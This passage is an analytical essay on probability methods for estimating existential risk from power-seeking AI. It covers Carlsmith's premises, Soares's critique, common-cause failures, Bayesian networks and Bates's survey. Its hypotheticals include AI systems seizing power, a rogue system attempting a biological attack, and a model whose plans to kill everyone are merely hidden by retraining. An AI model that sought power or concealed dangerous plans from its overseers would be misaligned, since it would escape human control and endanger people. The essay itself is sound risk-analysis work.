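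Carlsmith also doubts that his premises leave out much of the risk. He argues that almost any story in which AI seizes power involves capable planning systems, more than a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity. He doesn't believe that the exceptions, such as worlds where alignment is easy but people fail at it anyway, account for close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Even if they did, including them would only double his 5.1%, so missing routes of this kind can't explain the gap between his estimate and Soares's.

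### A tree with a branch for every route

A project at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to leave nothing out by dividing the whole future into branches. In Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, the basic step is to split the possible worlds into those with some property A and those without it, and then to take a weighted average:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe given A) + P(not A) × P(catastrophe given not A)

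The tree first separates worlds in which AI makes the catastrophe more likely from worlds in which it doesn't. These two groups cover every possibility, so no route can fall outside the tree. Where AI does make the catastrophe more likely, the tree distinguishes between danger that comes mostly from one AI system and danger that comes from several. The single-system branch then splits on whether the system has an internal model of the danger it is causing and, if so, whether it expects the danger to come about.

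Suppose a user gives a 70% chance to worlds where AI raises the risk, and thinks 40% of those worlds involve a single dangerous system and 60% involve several. If the risk is 20% with one system, 10% with several and 1% where AI doesn't raise it, the total risk is 0.7 × (0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10%) + 0.3 × 1%, or 10.1%.

The website has a button that resets every value to 50%. The total in a tree like this is then 50%, however many branches it has, because splitting a branch in two and giving both halves a 50% risk leaves the average unchanged. Setting every value to 50% gives 6.25% in the survival model and 1.6% in Carlsmith's. A tree therefore avoids the tendency of a product to shrink as its author adds stages, but there is no more evidence for its 50% than for the other two figures.

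A model can also cover every route without its user having considered them all. At the end of each branch, the user still has to judge the chance of catastrophe in one step. A branch such as "several dangerous AI systems" includes a wide range of futures, and a user who pictures only a few of them will leave the rest out of the estimate, much as Dung says of catch-alls.

While dividing up the single-system worlds in their tree, Herrington and colleagues noticed that they had been assuming a dangerous AI would intend the harm. They had given little thought to a powerful and otherwise aligned AI that makes a terrible mistake, and they now consider this much more likely than they used to. They compare anyone who rules it out to a chimpanzee who reasons that humans can fly to the moon and so would never be foolish enough to change their own planet's climate. Some of the increase in their estimate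 may reflect a real discovery, but support theory predicts that naming the scenario would also have raised it.

Readers complained that the tree is built on the wrong questions. One thought it basically irrelevant whether the AI has a model of the catastrophe, and wanted questions about how fast AI will improve, whether present alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will take the risk seriously. Another wanted a branch for an international ban. Herrington replied that people also use "AI" for simple systems, such as a missile detector that a nuclear power has allowed to trigger retaliation, and that a structure for everyone will contain some distinctions that mean nothing to a particular user. Having to use splits that all sides can accept is a real drawback, because those splits may not be the ones that help anybody choose a probability.

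### Allowing for a mistaken model

However many routes an estimator includes, the model itself might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. A reader who wants the actual probability has to add the cases in which it isn't:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

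In one example, a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader sees only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if it is. The total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Assuming that one argument in a thousand is flawed is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York State, which put the chance that the machine would produce a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps.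 Even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, which is more than a million times the risk it reported. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the safety argument had a gap. It had not accounted for the fact that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so a flaw in an argument doesn't necessarily mean that the danger was greater.

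Suppose a reader is 80% confident in a multistage model that gives a 0.5% risk of AI catastrophe, and would put the risk at 10% if the model is wrong. The corrected probability is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.4%. The table applies the same 80% confidence and 10% fallback risk to some estimates from Carlsmith and his reviewers.

| Estimate | Product of the stages | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
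| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 2.0% |
| The 0.5% model | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 37% |
| Soares | 77% | 64% |

The correction raises low estimates and lowers high ones, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. It barely changes Carlsmith's estimate but makes Thorstad's about 100,000 times higher. Thorstad could fairly reject both judgements, since he has argued at length that the case for AI seeking power is weak. But a reader who was 99% confident in his numbers, and put the risk at only 1% if they were wrong, would still arrive at 0.01%, which is 500 times his product. Anyone defending a total as low as his has to be almost certain of the whole model, not just of each stage.

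The formula doesn't supply the risk if the model is wrong, so the reader has to guess it. In the example with 80% trust, the model contributes only 0.4 of the 2.4 percentage points, and the reader's guess of 10% contributes the other two. A guess of 1% would make the total 0.6%, and a guess of 30% would make it 6.4%. Ord and colleagues call this the hardest term to estimate. For AI, estimating it requires the single overall judgement that the stages were supposed to replace. The reader could also count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two already covers some of the ways his model could be incomplete, so a reader who starts from the higher figure should make a smaller correction.

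A second argument helps only if it could be right when the first is wrong. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for using arguments like this. The study argued that any black holes the machine made would evaporate, and that even if they didn't, long-lived stars show that such black holes would be harmless. Dung's two kinds of model offer less protection when the same person supplies the inputs for both, because a mistake about how hard alignment is will affect both the upper and lower bounds.

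## Stages that share a cause

A single fact about the world can make several stages of a catastrophe more likely at once. An estimator who multiplies the stages' probabilities without accounting for this can get a total several times too low, even if each probability is correct on its own.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds, a worse kind in which each of six stages has a 90% chance of happening and a better kind in which each has a 30% chance. Each stage then has a 60% chance on average, and multiplying the six averages gives 4.7%. But all six stages happen in 53.1% of the worse worlds (0.9⁶) and 0.07% of the better ones (0.3⁶), so the chance that all six happen is the average of those two figures, 26.6%.

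The 4.7% is too low because 60% is the right conditional probability only for the first stage. Among 1,000 hypothetical worlds, 500 of each kind, the first stage happens in 450 of the worse worlds and 150 of the better ones, so 75% of the remaining worlds are of the worse kind. The probability of the second stage is therefore 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30%, which is also 75%. The second stage happens in 405 worse worlds and 45 better ones, so 90% of the worlds left are of the worse kind, and the probability of the third stage is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%.

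| Stage | Chance that the world is of the worse kind, before this stage | Stage probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 88% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89% | 29.6% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 26.6% |

Although no stage in this example causes another, each stage that happens is evidence that we are in the worse kind of world, where the remaining stages are also more likely.

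The error grows with the gap between the stage probabilities in the two kinds of world. If they were 70% and 50% instead of 90% and 30%, the true total would be 6.7%, not far above the naive product of 4.7%. With 80% and 40%, it would be 13.3%. The error also grows with the number of stages. At 90% and 30%, the true total is 1.25 times the naive product for two stages, 5.7 times for six and about 65 times for twelve.

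When any one of several events is enough for catastrophe, a shared cause lowers the overall probability instead of raising it. Six independent routes to catastrophe at 50% each give a 98% chance that at least one happens, as Soares calculated. If each route instead has a 90% chance in half of worlds and a 10% chance in the other half, the average is still 50%, but the chance of at least one falls to 73% because the routes tend to succeed or fail together.

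Carlsmith's stage probabilities are supposed to be conditional on the earlier stages. If he took those stages fully into account, his 5.1% already allows for shared causes. We can't tell whether he did from the fact that his figures don't rise steadily like those in the table, because his stages aren't equally likely to begin with.

Suppose Carlsmith's 40%, 65% and 40% for alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment were really averages over competent and incompetent civilisations, both equally likely. An incompetent civilisation might have probabilities of 60%, 90% and 65%, and a competent one 20%, 40% and 15%. The correct conditional probabilities would then be 40%, 78% and 59%, and his total would rise from 5.1% to 9.0%.

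### Causal and evidential links

Weak institutions might let a developer release a system with obvious faults and then fail to contain the damage. The link between these two stages is causal, because a condition in the world makes both more likely.

A link can also be evidential. A forecaster who is wrong about one stage, perhaps because they misunderstand how AI systems learn, is probably wrong about others in the same direction. Carlsmith's example of the lottery, the shark and the lightning includes such a link, although none of the three events causes another. He says that if you won the lottery just before New Year's Day, you should strongly suspect that whoever made the prediction had some uncanny foresight, and take the rest of it more seriously.

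Both kinds of link affect the arithmetic in the same way. The "worse world" in the example could be one with weak institutions or one in which the pessimists' theory of AI is correct. The difference matters for reducing the risk, because better institutions would lower several stage probabilities at once, but nobody can change whether a theory is correct.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith suggested that very rapid progress in AI, civilisational incompetence or Yudkowsky being right could link the stages.

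Rapid progress would affect several stages. Soares expects machine thinking to become suddenly more useful as its quality improves. He observes that he could do things with 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' work that he couldn't do with a million hours of six-year-olds' work. If AI systems crossed a threshold like that over a weekend, researchers would have little time to study dangerous systems before somebody deployed one. The first very large failure might also be the last, because the system that caused it could already be able to defeat everyone. Carlsmith expects slower progress, with years of work on systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to provide useful data.

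Soares illustrates incompetence with a developer whose AI system is drawing up plans to kill everyone. The developer retrains it until the plans stop appearing, ignores warnings that this has only hidden the problem, and goes ahead. Such an organisation makes a large failure more likely, and a civilisation full of them would probably respond badly to one. Carlsmith doubts that the heads of AI companies would respond so weakly to such blatant evidence, though he is less sure about subtler warning signs. He also thinks some kinds of incompetence could slow the deployment of dangerous systems. For example, people may overreact to small accidents or distrust a technology merely because it is strange.

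The third possible shared cause is evidential. Carlsmith turns it into an alternative two-stage argument, in which AGI arrives by 2070 and the pessimists at MIRI are right about what happens next. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving by then and the pessimists a 10% chance of being right. If AGI arrives, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% if the pessimists are right and 3% if they are wrong. The total probability of catastrophe is then 65% × (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 3%), or 7.6%, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the pessimists are right.

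Carlsmith doubts that every pair of stages has a causal link. He thinks the absolute difficulty of alignment has little to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well civilisation responds, so the best links he can suggest between them are evidential, such as Yudkowsky being right. This is plausible for the technical problem itself, which presumably isn't harder if somebody builds a powerful system in 2035 instead of 2065, but the later date would give researchers 30 more years to work on it. Soares says he would be much more optimistic if AGI came after 2070. He doesn't think alignment has to be extraordinarily hard for everyone to die, only too hard to finish before somebody deploys a dangerous system. Carlsmith's alignment difficulty stage compares how hard safe and unsafe systems are to build, which surely depends partly on how much research people have done by then. Timelines may therefore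 have a stronger causal link to this stage than his remark about absolute difficulty suggests.

Whether stages share a cause matters for explaining the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%. Carlsmith guesses that he is somewhat more optimistic than Soares about many different things, including the ease of alignment, the speed of progress and society's competence, and that these differences add up. They add up fully only if they are separate. Someone who assigns 85% to each of six stages, leaving a 15% doubt about each, gets an overall probability of 38% if the doubts are independent, but 85% if all six are the same doubt. The reviewers who were most pessimistic about one of Carlsmith's middle stages were often pessimistic about the others too, so a single disagreement may explain several of their answers.

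### When one stage makes the next less likely

In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lectures on engineering reliability, Rausand distinguishes positive from negative dependence. With negative dependence, one failure makes another less likely. His example is a pair of machines that disturb each other with heat or vibration. When one is down for repair, the other runs in better conditions and is less likely to fail.

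An AI disaster could have a similar effect if it frightened people into acting. Carlsmith imagines a rogue system that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before the world stops it by shutting down the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He can readily imagine research bans afterwards, and countries threatening to bomb one another's largest computing centres.

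Suppose a trillion-dollar failure would have a 40% chance of growing into permanent disempowerment if people carried on as before. If the failure has a 50% chance of provoking a crackdown, and a crackdown cuts the risk to 10%, the stage probability is 25%. With Carlsmith's other figures, the total would then be 3.2% instead of 5.1%. Carlsmith meant his 40% to include people's reactions already, so this example doesn't correct his estimate.

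Soares agreed that a disaster like the one Carlsmith described might change people's minds, but he thought it very unlikely to happen because a system would have to be capable enough to do that much damage but not capable enough to win. He expected the world to fail to learn from smaller disasters, as he thought it had with Covid-19, which he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics. He doubted that even the pandemic would stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists deliberately make pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling but offered Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as counterexamples, since these much smaller disasters turned many people against nuclear power.

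The same failure can therefore raise or lower the probability of the next stage. It is evidence that developers are careless and their systems dangerous, which makes disempowerment more likely, but it may also provoke a response that prevents disempowerment. Deciding which effect is larger requires a judgement about politics as much as about AI. A forecaster who assumes that dependence between stages raises the total probability will sometimes adjust the estimate in the wrong direction.

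### The fire at Browns Ferry

Nuclear engineers worry about shared causes because their designs rely on backups. If one cooling system fails, another should take over, and the chance of losing both is very small as long as they fail independently.

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing a hole in the wall between Unit 1's reactor building and a room full of electrical cables. They had opened the old seal to run more cables through the hole. *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant*, a bulletin from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that they were using a candle flame to check a temporary seal for air leaks. The seal was made of polyurethane foam, and the candle set it alight, according to the NRC's history, *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*.

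The cables in that room carried power and control signals for the plant's safety systems and for their backups. The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* gives the sequence of events at Unit 1. The fire began at about 12:20 pm, and some 20 minutes later the emergency cooling controls began behaving strangely. The operator shut the reactor down at 12:51. Within ten minutes, the fire had cut power to cooling equipment and the main steam valves had closed, which stopped the pumps that normally supplied the reactor with water.

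A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the reactor still needed water. The operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure enough for another set of pumps, the condensate booster pumps, to supply it. At 6 pm the relief valves failed in the closed position and the pressure rose again, leaving only some small pumps that normally served the control rods to supply water. The operators regained control of the valves at 9:50 pm and restored normal shutdown cooling the next morning.

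Accounts differ on how close the plant came to a meltdown. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Electrical Cable Fire at the Quad Cities Nuclear Plant* credits heroic improvisation with preventing two meltdowns. But according to the NRC record, the reactor had enough cooling water throughout, the level stayed at least 1.22 metres above the fuel, and the operators had other ways to add water. Some of those were also improvised, such as fitting a short piece of pipe stored nearby, but given these options, the claim that only heroism prevented a meltdown looks exaggerated.

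Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, reports that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's, and concludes that "a common cause can defeat multiple barriers". The plant had two supposedly independent sets of safety equipment, and according to Nuclear Engineering International, nobody had expected a fire to affect both. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have left out the risk that one fire could disable both. New fire rules followed, and plants commonly met them by separating a system's cables from those of its backup.

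### The beta factor

Rausand divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed together. At Browns Ferry, the root cause was a candle held to flammable foam, and the coupling factor was that the cables ran through the same place. He describes looking for coupling factors as a search for similarities between items, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or location.

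When engineers know of a specific shared cause, they can include it in their model as a separate event. For example, two pressure sensors might both fail because dirt has blocked the pipe that feeds them, so engineers add a "blocked pipe" event with its own probability. Carlsmith similarly proposes turning whatever links his premises into a premise of its own.

Engineers often handle the remaining shared causes with the beta-factor model, which also dates from 1975. Beta is the fraction of an item's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that such a cause disables every similar item at once.

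Suppose two backups each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million demands (0.001 × 0.001). If beta is 10%, a shared cause disables both once in 10,000 demands (0.1 × 0.001). Independent failures add less than one in a million to that, so the backups fail together about 100 times as often as they would if all their failures were independent.

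Adding a third backup would lower the chance of a total failure to one in a billion if failures were independent. With a beta of 10%, the chance would stay at about one in 10,000, because the shared cause would disable the third backup too. Assuming that a shared cause disables every item at once exaggerates the problem when the cause affects only some items, or affects them at different times. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a damp room, where humidity makes every detector more likely to fail but the failures may be far apart in time.

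Engineers can estimate beta from records of past failures, but shared failures are rare, so they often use checklists or expert judgement instead. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, differences in design, and staff training. Each "yes" adds to a score, which a table converts into a beta between 1% and 10% for sensors and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that process their signals. For the two backups above, raising beta from 1% to 10% makes a joint failure about nine times as likely.

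Analysts also have to decide which components are similar enough to fail together. NRC staff and Idaho National Laboratory have discussed the need for better guidance on this, because a badly chosen group can make the estimated risk too high. So the method requires judgement even for valves and sensors, though engineers can at least inspect the equipment and check their judgements against some recorded failures.

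Similar reasoning applies to the survival model, in which humanity's four ways of surviving resemble a system with three backups. The moderate optimist gave each a 50% chance of failing and arrived at a 6.25% chance that all four fail. If each instead has an 80% chance of failing in half of worlds and a 20% chance in the other half, its average chance of failing is still 50%, but the chance that all four fail is 20.6%. No checklist exists for choosing the 80% and 20% figures. For instance, alignment and oversight might fail together if both relied on the same training methods, but nobody has a record of past cases to estimate how often that would happen.

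### Writing the links down

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events with arrows from each event to those it directly influences. Each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of whether the events that point to it happen. In a network for the two-worlds example, the event "the world is of the worse kind" has an arrow to each of the six stages.

That network needs 13 numbers, one for the chance of the worse world and two for each stage. The 60%, 75%, 84% and so on then follow by arithmetic, so nobody has to imagine what passing three stages would imply. This is the method's main attraction for multistage estimates, since Yudkowsky and Kaufman agree that people are bad at absorbing the implications of several surprising events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that a network can update its probabilities as new evidence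 arrives.

The number of judgements grows quickly, however. If a second yes-or-no factor affects every stage, each stage needs four probabilities instead of two, one for each combination of the factors. The total is then 26, even if the two factors are independent. Three factors need 51 and five need 197, whereas Carlsmith's chain needs only six. A forecaster can leave out some arrows, perhaps by assuming that civilisational competence has no effect on timelines, but each such assumption is also a judgement.

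Even considering the inputs in pairs soon becomes laborious, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, which they consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping that software evade detection. But they also warn that describing the links between inputs can introduce new quantities so uncertain that the added detail is no longer useful.

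Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops. For example, an AI accident might lead to regulation that makes further accidents rarer, which then weakens support for the regulation. To represent this loop, the modeller has to repeat the same events for successive years, with a new set of probabilities for each year.

A network with only one shared factor is much more manageable, but its result may depend heavily on that factor. In the two-worlds example, lowering the chance of the worse world from 50% to 20% cuts the total from 26.6% to 10.7%. Raising all six of the better world's stage probabilities from 30% to 40% instead increases the total only from 26.6% to 26.8%. Two people who disagreed about the total would do best to argue about how likely the worse world is and what would happen in it, though they would have no failure records to consult on either question.

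## Uncertain inputs and the choice between mean, median and geometric mean

A forecaster who is unsure of a stage's probability can list several values and estimate how likely each is to be right. Suppose a catastrophe requires two stages, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 3% or 33%. If the uncertainties about the two stages are independent, the four possible combinations of values are equally likely.

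| First stage | Second stage | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.09% |
| 3% | 33% | 0.99% |
| 33% | 3% | 0.99% |
| 33% | 33% | 10.89% |

The arithmetic mean of the four products is 3.2%, while their median and geometric mean (the fourth root of all four multiplied together) are both 1%. The same beliefs can therefore produce a reported risk of 3.2% or 1%, depending on the choice of average.

Someone betting on the catastrophe should use 3.2%. In 10,000 imaginary worlds, 2,500 for each row of the table, the catastrophe happens about 2, 25, 25 and 272 times, or 324 times in all. The forecaster could have reached the same figure without listing the combinations, because the mean of 3% and 33% is 18%, and 18% × 18% is 3.2%. The general rule is:

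mean of (X × Y) = mean of X × mean of Y, if the doubts about X and Y are independent

The rule holds for any number of stages, so spread alone doesn't change the probability to bet on, though it pushes most of the distribution below that probability. The next table shows this for six stages that each average 60% and are equally likely to have the lower or the higher value.

| Possible values at each stage | Arithmetic mean of the products | Median and geometric mean | Share of products below the arithmetic mean |
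|---|---|---|---|
| 60% only | 4.7% | 4.7% | – |
| 50% or 70% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 66% |
| 30% or 90% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| 20% or 100% | 4.7% | 0.8% | 89% |

The median falls because low values shrink a product by a larger factor than high values can raise it. Replacing 60% with 20% divides the product by three, while replacing it with 100% multiplies it by only 1.7.

If the doubts about different stages are linked, the mean changes too. Suppose the two stages in the first example are equally likely to be both 3% or both 33%. The mean product is then 5.5%, raised by the same effect as the shared cause in the two-worlds example. Carlsmith's range of 0.1% to 40% also reflects linked doubts, since he reached the extremes by moving all his premises in the same direction. If he gave each extreme a 10% chance and his central 5.1% the other 80%, his betting probability would be 8.1%.

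### The method from the Fermi paradox

The best-known argument for taking this kind of spread seriously concerns extraterrestrial life. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life at each should produce many civilisations, yet astronomers have found none, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Astronomers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the time a civilisation remains detectable. Most astronomers who use it enter a single number for each factor.

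*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy model to show what this leaves out. The model multiplies nine factors to get the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely. Setting all nine to the midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an expected 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy is then less than one in 10⁴³. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

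Both calculations give an expected number of 100 civilisations, as follows from the rule for independent factors, but they give different chances of finding none. Some combinations of low factors make life so rare that it probably arises nowhere, while combinations of higher factors produce thousands of civilisations and keep the mean at 100.

For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues randomly drew one previously published value for each factor, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median 100, but 30% of the products were below one, which means a galaxy that is probably empty. When they used their own ranges instead, the mean was 27 million, the median 0.32 and the share below one 52%. Much of that share came from uncertainty about the rate at which life begins, for which they thought a range of 200 orders of magnitude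 was conservative. When they fixed every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the share was still 41%.

Spread matters so much here because all the stars share the same unknown factors. For a single star, spread makes no difference, because the chance of a civilisation there is one in a billion whether or not the factors are uncertain. The probability of an AI catastrophe resembles the single-star case, since it is the chance of an event on one Earth.

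Bates explains the paradox with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none. If the coin instead decided whether the risk from AI was 3% or 33%, the risk before anyone saw the coin would be 18%, the average of the two.

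### A survey of 42 people

Bates, a health economist, applied the same method to AI in 2022 for an essay contest held by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that wanted to test its own estimates. The fund estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe if AGI arrived, and said that a figure of 3%, for example, would greatly change its plans.

The questionnaire adapted Carlsmith's premises. It assumed that someone would invent AGI, so it had no timelines stage, and it set no deadline for the catastrophe. It added a stage to exclude cases where people deliberately order an AI to do something catastrophic. The 42 respondents came from the blog Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

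| Stage, given the stages above | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
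| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| *Product of the six averages* | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| *Direct estimate of the whole* | 23.2% | 39.1% |

A computer then built 5,000 synthetic chains, each by drawing a random answer for every stage, usually from a different respondent each time, and multiplying the six answers. One chain might combine a pessimist's answer on alignment with an optimist's answer on disempowerment. About half the chains came out below 3%, and around 5% of them came out at 50% or more. Their arithmetic mean was about 9.6%, but Bates chose 1.6% as the headline figure.

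That 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, converted back into a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The method doesn't work with answers of 0% or 100%, so Bates changed those to 1% and 99%.

According to the essay, the figure is low because high draws can't make up for low ones. That explains why a typical chain is low, but the arithmetic mean of all the chains already reflects this effect.

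Bates also found that 35% to 40% of the experts' chains gave a risk below 3%. Merging the six stages into four made very low risks rarer but hardly changed the geometric mean. When Bates varied Carlsmith's own probabilities by no more than 1%, the products stayed close to Carlsmith's original estimate. These checks confirm that the skew is real but don't determine which average is right.

Removing extreme answers at each stage, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. The headline estimate therefore depended heavily on a few very low answers.

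### The average to bet on

Readers of the essay objected that a bettor should use the arithmetic mean. One of them noted that 7.6% of the chains had a risk above 35%. If the chains represent equally likely worlds, those chains alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7%, to the total risk, so the total can't be 1.6%.

Another reader described a game with two coins. The first is fair. The second is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. The player wins if both land heads, so the probability of winning is either 1% or 49%. Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. Over 1,000 such games, with a newly chosen second coin each time, the player wins about 250 and gains an average of $5 per game. The arithmetic mean of 1% and 49% is 25%, so a player who uses it would correctly choose to play. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds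 to a probability of 9%, so a player who uses it would expect to lose an average of $11 per game and would refuse.

Bates replied that both averages are only summaries, and admitted to only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds. The essay's more important claim was that people should look at the whole distribution. It compares anyone who relies on an average to a shopkeeper who orders trousers for 1.97 legs because that is the average number per person. The comparison works for a shopkeeper, who has to serve particular customers, but a bettor has to accept or refuse one bet before knowing which world is real, and needs a single probability to do so.

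The reader who made the point about the chains above 35% also asked how 1.6% could be right if the respondents' stage probabilities were right too. Bates answered that most respondents were wrong, because each had given a single number for something uncertain. That answer risks counting the uncertainty twice. Someone who is unsure whether a probability is 40% or 80% and writes 60% has already averaged the two, so the total should not be lowered again for the same doubt.

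A multistage estimate can be too high if people give the value they consider most likely at each stage instead of the mean. Suppose someone thinks a stage's probability is 70%, but allows a one in four chance that it is only 10%. The mean is 55%. Six stages at 70% multiply to 11.8%, but six at 55% multiply to 2.8%, so using the most likely value would make the total about four times as high as it should be. Asking respondents for the mean at each stage would fix this error, so the error is not a reason to use a geometric mean at the end.

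### How mixing the answers changed the result

The synthetic chains also lose the connections between one person's answers. A commenter described an optimist who answers 10% at all six stages and a pessimist who answers 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.0001% for the optimist and 94% for the pessimist. Mixing their answers mostly produces chains that neither would accept, in which some stages are very unlikely and others almost certain.

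| Average | Each person's own chain | Mixed chains |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.40% | 0.10% |

Bates called correlation the strongest objection to applying the method to AI. The respondents' answers were more correlated than chance would predict, though mostly at the alignment stage. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers gave an arithmetic mean of 17.3%, so mixing answers from different respondents had lowered the mean by 44%. The essay described an error of about half as tolerable in an estimate that was uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but it is too large for somebody deciding whether the risk is above or below 15%.

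Whether to keep the correlation between a person's answers depends on its cause. Mixing different people's answers discards real information if pessimists give high answers at every stage because they hold a theory of AI that might be true, but it may remove a bias if they do so only because they are gloomy. Carlsmith's exchange with Soares suggests that theories explain at least some of the correlation, since both men linked several stages to the speed of AI progress.

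Two mathematical identities provide a check on the survey's figures. First, mixing respondents' answers should leave the geometric mean of the probabilities unchanged, as it does in the table above. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and the average of that sum doesn't depend on whose answers are combined. Second, the arithmetic mean of the mixed chains should equal the product of the stage averages, because the inputs are independent. The published figures appear to break both identities, since the geometric mean fell from 2.3% to 1.6%, and the arithmetic mean of the mixed chains is 9.6%, far below the 18.7% product of the stage averages.

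The second discrepancy arises because the stage averages that multiply to 18.7% are geometric means of odds, while the identity requires arithmetic means. When a reader asked in the comments for the product of the arithmetic means, Bates calculated 9.74%, which is close enough to 9.6% that random sampling and a few missing answers can explain the difference.

The first identity doesn't apply to odds, so the optimist and pessimist's 0.40% fell to 0.10%. Mixing their answers breaks up the pessimist's chain of estimates, and a probability near 100% has very high odds. Bates attributed the fall from 2.3% to 1.6% to missing answers, but had also approximated the geometric mean because the computer couldn't take a 5,000th root. Neither the essay nor the comments show how much the use of odds, the missing answers and the approximation each contributed to that fall.

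| Calculation from the 42 respondents | Using arithmetic means | Using geometric means of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each stage, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Multiply mixed answers, then average | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from applying the geometric mean of odds at a different point in the calculation, although the essay presents it as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. The arithmetic means in the first and last rows are almost identical, so adding the spread had no real effect on the betting probability. The geometric mean of odds is pulled further than the arithmetic mean towards answers near 0% or 100%. For example, it combines 99%, 90% and 50% into 91%, whereas their arithmetic mean is 80%. It therefore gives a higher average for the stage probabilities, most of which are high,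 and a lower one for the products, most of which are low.

The table also casts doubt on the claim that respondents were consistent. Bates thought they were because their direct estimate of 23.2% was close to 18.7%. But the direct estimate is also a geometric mean of odds, so it is better compared with the same average of respondents' own products, which is 2.3%, about a tenth of the direct estimate. A few very small products may account for much of the gap, but Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's stages also multiplied to less than they believed overall.

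### Pooling forecasters who disagree

In the coin game, one person is unsure which of two probabilities is right. Disagreement between people is a different problem, because a forecaster's answer is evidence about the world and may be wrong. *Dissolving AI Risk* treats the spread of respondents' answers as though it were one person's uncertainty.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears one expert give a claim a 1% probability and another give it 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and the listener has no idea which, the coin game applies again and the answer is 5.5%. But if both experts are partly right and each has noticed something the other missed, neither average is obviously correct.

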